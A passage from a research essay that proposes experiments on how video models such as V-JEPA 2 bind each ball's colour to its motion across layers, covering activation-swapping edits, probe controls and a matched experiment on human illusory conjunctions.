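These results would support the conjecture. Between layers 12 and 22, information about the directions of motion (left or right) falls by about an eighth, whereas information about which ball is moving in which direction falls by more than three quarters. The own-patch advantage falls from 0.59 to 0.09 bits.

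Different results at layer 22 would change the conclusion. If accuracy on directions had also fallen to 70 per cent, the network might only have made motion harder to read. If accuracy on owners had stayed at 90 per cent while the own-patch advantage disappeared, the pairing would still have been present in a form that did not depend on the balls' own patches.

The comparison should also account for the number of middle layers tested. The middle third of V-JEPA 2 Large contains eight layers (relative depth 0.35 to 0.65), and the best of eight noisy scores will tend to be higher than a single score from the last layer even if the layers are equally good. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing the best middle layer on one set of layouts and comparing it with the last layer on another set.

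### What four accounts predict

There are at least four explanations for a peak in the middle of the network, and they predict different combinations of results.

| Account | Directions | Owners | Own-patch advantage | Exchanging motion between the balls' patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding itself peaks mid-network | Rise, then stay high | Peak in the middle, then fall | Peaks in the middle, then falls | Works in the middle, weakens later |
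| Only the accessibility of motion peaks | Peak in the middle, then fall | Fall in step with directions | Falls in step with directions | Still works in late layers, if the edit captures the harder code |
| Binding persists but spreads across patches | Stay high | Stay high for probes that read all patches | Falls | Fails in late layers unless it includes other patches |
| The peak follows the training objective | Peak at different depths in different models | Same | Same | Same |

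Single-ball videos cannot separate the first three accounts, because they can't be used to measure which ball a direction belongs to. Joseph and colleagues found that direction information spreads across the frame after a relative depth of about 0.35, which makes the spreading account a serious possibility. Spreading is also the easiest account to mistake for a loss of binding, because reading only the balls' own patches would show a peak and a decline in both cases.

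The training-objective account is compatible with any of the others, since the objective could determine where binding peaks in one model and where it spreads in another. Testing it requires more than one network. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 are the obvious pair to start with, but they differ in training data as well as objective. A cleaner test would train the same architecture twice on the same videos, with a different objective each time.

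Researchers could train one copy of a video model to predict representations of single frames and another to predict representations from an encoder that processes the whole clip. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) argues that single-frame targets cannot contain instantaneous velocity, whatever the encoder, because a single rendered frame shows only where things are. This argument does not apply directly to V-JEPA 2, whose blocks span two frames and whose targets come from a whole-clip encoder. If the objective determines what the late layers encode, information about motion should fade near the output mainly in the copy with single-frame targets. It might not fade even there, because predicting where the balls will be in later frames still requires their velocities.

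### Exchanging the balls' motion inside the network

To test whether the network relies on the pairing, researchers would swap the parts of the activations that represent each ball's motion and check whether the network's predictions for the two balls also swap.

Assouel and colleagues have done something similar with still images in Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. Each image contained four objects, and the model had to name the colour of an object given its shape. Averaging over many images, they measured the difference D between the attention keys of patches at position A and position B. They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B:

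K′_A = K_A + D

K′_B = K_B − D

The edit changes which patches attention selects but not the values it retrieves from them, so the colours stay where they were. In layers 21 to 28 of the language model (relative depth 0.74 to 1), the edit was 93 to 99 per cent effective at making the model report the other object's colour. It was far less effective in earlier layers or in all layers at once, so the video experiment should test each layer and short runs of layers separately.

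In a video encoder, the exchange could act on the activations themselves. Let h_red be the activations of a patch of the red ball, h_blue those of the matching patch of the blue ball, and P the projection onto the subspace that carries direction at that layer. The edit is

h′_red = h_red − P h_red + P h_blue

h′_blue = h_blue − P h_blue + P h_red

The edit leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged, including the colours if P is well chosen. The remaining layers of the encoder then run as usual, followed by the predictor. Alam measured the effect of each edit at layer 5, so edits to later layers could not affect the measurement. Measuring at the predictor's output avoids this problem because the predictor runs after every encoder layer.

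The exchange needs clips in which the balls move at right angles to each other, such as red left and blue up. Exchanging their directions then makes the red ball go up and the blue ball go left, whereas reversing all the motion in the clip makes the red ball go right and the blue ball go down. If the balls moved in opposite directions, such as red left and blue right, the two edits would look the same, because both would make the red ball go right and the blue ball go left.

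The model would receive the first eight frames of each clip and predict the representation of the last eight. Each clip should have a counterpart in which the balls' directions are swapped but both balls are in almost the same places in the last frames before the cut. Limiting the edit to those frames would keep it from transferring information about position along with information about motion. A probe would then read the predicted positions of the red and blue balls from the predictor's output.

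The closest study of this kind in video is by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*. They trained a video generator on masses bouncing on springs, where red masses always moved slowly and blue ones quickly. Given a red mass that moved quickly, the model often generated slow motion in the frames that followed. They compared its activations with those from a clip that differed only in colour, added the difference back at one point in the network, and measured how far the generated motion changed:

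R = (edited result − original result) / (counterpart's result − original result)

R is 0 if the edit has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the counterpart. The same score would work for the two balls, using each ball's predicted position as the result.

Edits near the start of the network restored the fast motion, but they abruptly stopped working at a certain depth. In a larger pretrained model, this change came between blocks 12 and 13 (relative depth 0.41 to 0.45) after one kind of training, and between blocks 14 and 15 (0.48 to 0.52) after another. Each video contained only one mass, so the experiment did not test which object the motion belonged to.

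The edits also changed colour, and making the motion faster shifted the mass towards blue. The two-ball experiment should therefore measure the predicted colours as well as positions. If the red ball turned blue and kept moving left, the edit would have swapped the balls' identities rather than their motion.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that replacing a video diffusion model's whole representation at a single middle-to-late layer (between about layers 15 and 35) was enough to change which of two objects the model treated as its target. Because the experiment replaced everything at that layer, it does not show which features the model had bound to the target.

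Two more edits would serve as controls. Exchanging the motion of two balls that move in the same direction should change nothing. Exchanging a random subspace with the same number of dimensions should have much less effect than exchanging the direction subspace.

### What a failed exchange would mean

If the exchange changed nothing, the simplest explanation would be that the edit had missed most of the information about direction. Suppose 40 equally important dimensions carry direction and the edit exchanges 10 of them. The red ball's patches would then contain three parts "left" to one part "up", which corresponds to a direction only 18 degrees from left. After eight frames, the ball would be about 10 pixels off its original course, less than the width of a patch, so the experiment would seem to have failed.

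Joseph and colleagues' steering results show that this is a practical danger. They edited activations in layer 8 (relative depth 0.35) to try to turn every motion direction towards a single target angle, and measured the error with a probe trained on separate videos. The average error was 82.9 degrees before the edit. Steering with one to five probes left it above 50 degrees, while steering with 20 probes, which cover 40 dimensions, reduced it to 11.9 degrees. The evaluation probe read the edited activations directly, so the lower error does not show that later layers would respond to the edit.

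Exchanging more dimensions disturbs unrelated features more, because a subspace with k of a layer's d dimensions contains, on average, k/d of any unrelated random direction. Joseph and colleagues list 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8, out of 1,024, so the exchange would also move about 13 per cent of an unrelated feature. For layers 20 to 23 (relative depth 0.87 to 1), they list 400 dimensions, or 39 per cent. All four late layers have the same figure, so it may reflect a limit on the number of probes rather than the true size of the code. Either way, it will be much harder near the output to exchange one feature without disturbing others, and a weaker effect there would not by itself mean looser binding.

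The path of the edit can also matter. In a model of a car on a hill, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving the activations along a straight line made the car jump to its destination, while following the curve of the model's natural activations moved it smoothly. V-JEPA 2 represents direction as a ring, so a straight line between two directions passes through the inside of the ring, where the network may never have had to operate. A complete exchange ends at values that occur naturally for the other ball, but a partial exchange does not.

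The information could also have moved elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' model, the signal for the other motion was still measurable after edits stopped working. By then, attention had copied the chosen motion from the observed frames into the tokens for future frames. A stronger edit further along that route restored the right motion, though too strong an edit overshot it. V-JEPA 2's encoder has no tokens for future frames, because the predictor comes after it, but its background patches could hold copies of each ball's direction.

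A series of larger replacements would help to separate these explanations:

1. Replace every patch at the chosen layer with its activations from the counterpart clip. The predictions must then match the counterpart's exactly, so any other result means that the code has a mistake.
2. Replace only the two balls' patches. If this works but the exchange failed, the edit used the wrong subspace or too small a one.
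3. If replacing the balls' patches fails, add the background patches in stages. If the predictions change only when the edit includes them, the network relies on copies of the pairing outside the balls.

Even a failure at step 2 would therefore not be evidence that the layer had lost the pairing unless the owner probe also failed, over all patches and with more than one kind of probe.

### Controls for the probes

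A powerful probe may learn much of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this by giving each word a random label and training the same probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They recommend probes that do much better on the real task than on the random one. For the balls, researchers could sort the layouts into 64 types by path and speed, and give each type a random label of "left" or "right".

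Memorising layouts could not directly raise the owner score, since every layout occurs equally often with both answers. But a probe that receives each patch's place and time along with its activations could work out the direction itself, even at layer 0, by comparing the red ball's early and late positions. Experimenters should therefore also run the same probe on the input patches, before any attention, and report each layer's improvement over that baseline.

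The curve across layers should also have the same shape with linear, quadratic and small neural-network probes. The amount of information they recover will differ, as Huang and colleagues found, and the size of other effects can also depend on the probe. In DINOv3, Singal found that the "same object" score fell from near to distant patches with all three probes, by 0.19 with the quadratic probe, 0.33 with the linear one and 0.44 with the small neural network. The existence of the decline is therefore better established than its size.

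Testing an untrained copy of V-JEPA 2 would show how much of the curve comes from the architecture. This matters because Uselis and colleagues' untrained network already passed on a good deal of binding information. If the untrained copy of V-JEPA 2 had the same peak, training could not explain the peak.

Position is harder to control. In Joseph and colleagues' videos, the ball started within 2 metres of the centre along each axis, and the fastest balls travelled more than 4 metres, so a ball that ends up far to the left has probably been moving left. By a rough calculation, a linear prediction of direction from the ball's final position alone would have an R² of about 0.6 if the ball stayed in view. This is well below the 0.97 they report in V-JEPA 2, so position can't account for the whole result, but it could account for a moderate score.

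*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by randomising where an object started and stopped, and by testing the probe on trajectories left out of its training data. Some of the problem remains because a ball that moves left must always finish to the left of where it started. No set of clips can therefore balance the start, middle and end of the path all at once.

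The reversed pairs control for the middle position. Two smaller test sets could control for the starting and final positions. One would contain pairs that start in the same place and move apart, so a probe that relied on the starting position would fail on it. The other would contain pairs that finish in the same place, which would do the same for a probe that relied on the final position. The lowest of the three scores would be the safest to report.

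The last control is to test combinations of features that the probe has not seen together. With six colours and four directions there are 24 kinds of moving ball, and the training clips could leave out six of them while still including every colour and every direction. Huang and colleagues' restricted quadratic probe is suitable, with direction in place of shape. For colour c and direction m, its score is

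xᵀ U_cᵀ V_m x + b

Here x is the activation vector, U_c reads the colour, V_m reads the direction and b is a constant. All red balls share U_red, and all leftward balls share V_left. If training leaves out green balls that move left, the probe can still learn U_green and V_left from other clips. If it then succeeds on green balls moving left, that would suggest that the layer pairs colours and directions by a general rule. If it fails, the layer may have a separate code for each combination, or it may have a general rule that this probe cannot read.

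### A matched experiment with people

Like a person, a video-language model could say which way the red ball moved, but a wrong answer would be hard to interpret, because the model might encode the direction and still fail to report it. Lee and colleagues showed such models videos of one moving object. A probe on LLaVA-Video's vision encoder recovered the direction with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but the model chose the right answer from four options only 27.6 per cent of the time, when chance was 25 per cent. Lee and colleagues describe this as a failure to bind direction to the right answer, which is different from failing to bind direction to an object. After training on questions about direction, the model was right 99.7 per cent of the time on simple videos of the same kind, so it would be reasonable to use a model trained this way in the two-ball test.

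In the experiment with people, participants would see two coloured balls moving for perhaps a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that masks them. A colour would then appear, and participants would report whether the ball of that colour had moved left, right, up or down. Researchers would count how often they reported the other ball's direction, a form of illusory conjunction. On some trials, participants would also have to report two digits at the edges of the screen, to draw attention away from the balls. The timing should be the same with and without the digits, because differences in timing complicated earlier studies of attention and illusory conjunctions.

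The balls should again move at right angles. Suppose red moves left, blue moves up, and the question is about red. The answer "up" could be an exchange or a simple misperception of red's direction. "Down" is also 90 degrees from left, but neither ball moved that way, so it can serve as the baseline:

exchange rate = rate of "up" answers − rate of "down" answers

In an invented example, participants answer "left" on 80 per cent of trials, "up" on 11, "down" on 4 and "right" on 5. The exchange rate is 7 percentage points. The directions and colours would rotate across trials to cancel out any general preference for saying "up".

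Single-ball trials would establish whether people could see the motion. If they were right 95 per cent of the time with one ball but often gave the other ball's direction with two, the difficulty would lie mainly in keeping track of which ball moved in which direction. Zier and colleagues exchanged colours and directions to study memory in the brain, but this experiment would measure the mistakes people make when they report what they saw just after a brief display.

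People and networks should be tested on the same layouts so that their results can be compared. Some layouts will be harder because the balls are closer together, faster or more similar in colour. If 40 participants each saw all 60 layouts six times, every layout would receive 240 answers, enough to estimate an 11 per cent error rate to within about 4 percentage points. For each layer, researchers could then correlate the owner probe's loss on a layout with people's exchange rate on it. The direction probe's loss should serve as a comparison, in case some motion is simply hard for both people and networks to detect.

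If the middle layers matched people's exchanges best, they would have similar weaknesses to people in pairing colour with motion. That would not show that they bind features most tightly, because a layer that paired every ball's colour and motion correctly would make no mistakes to compare with people's.
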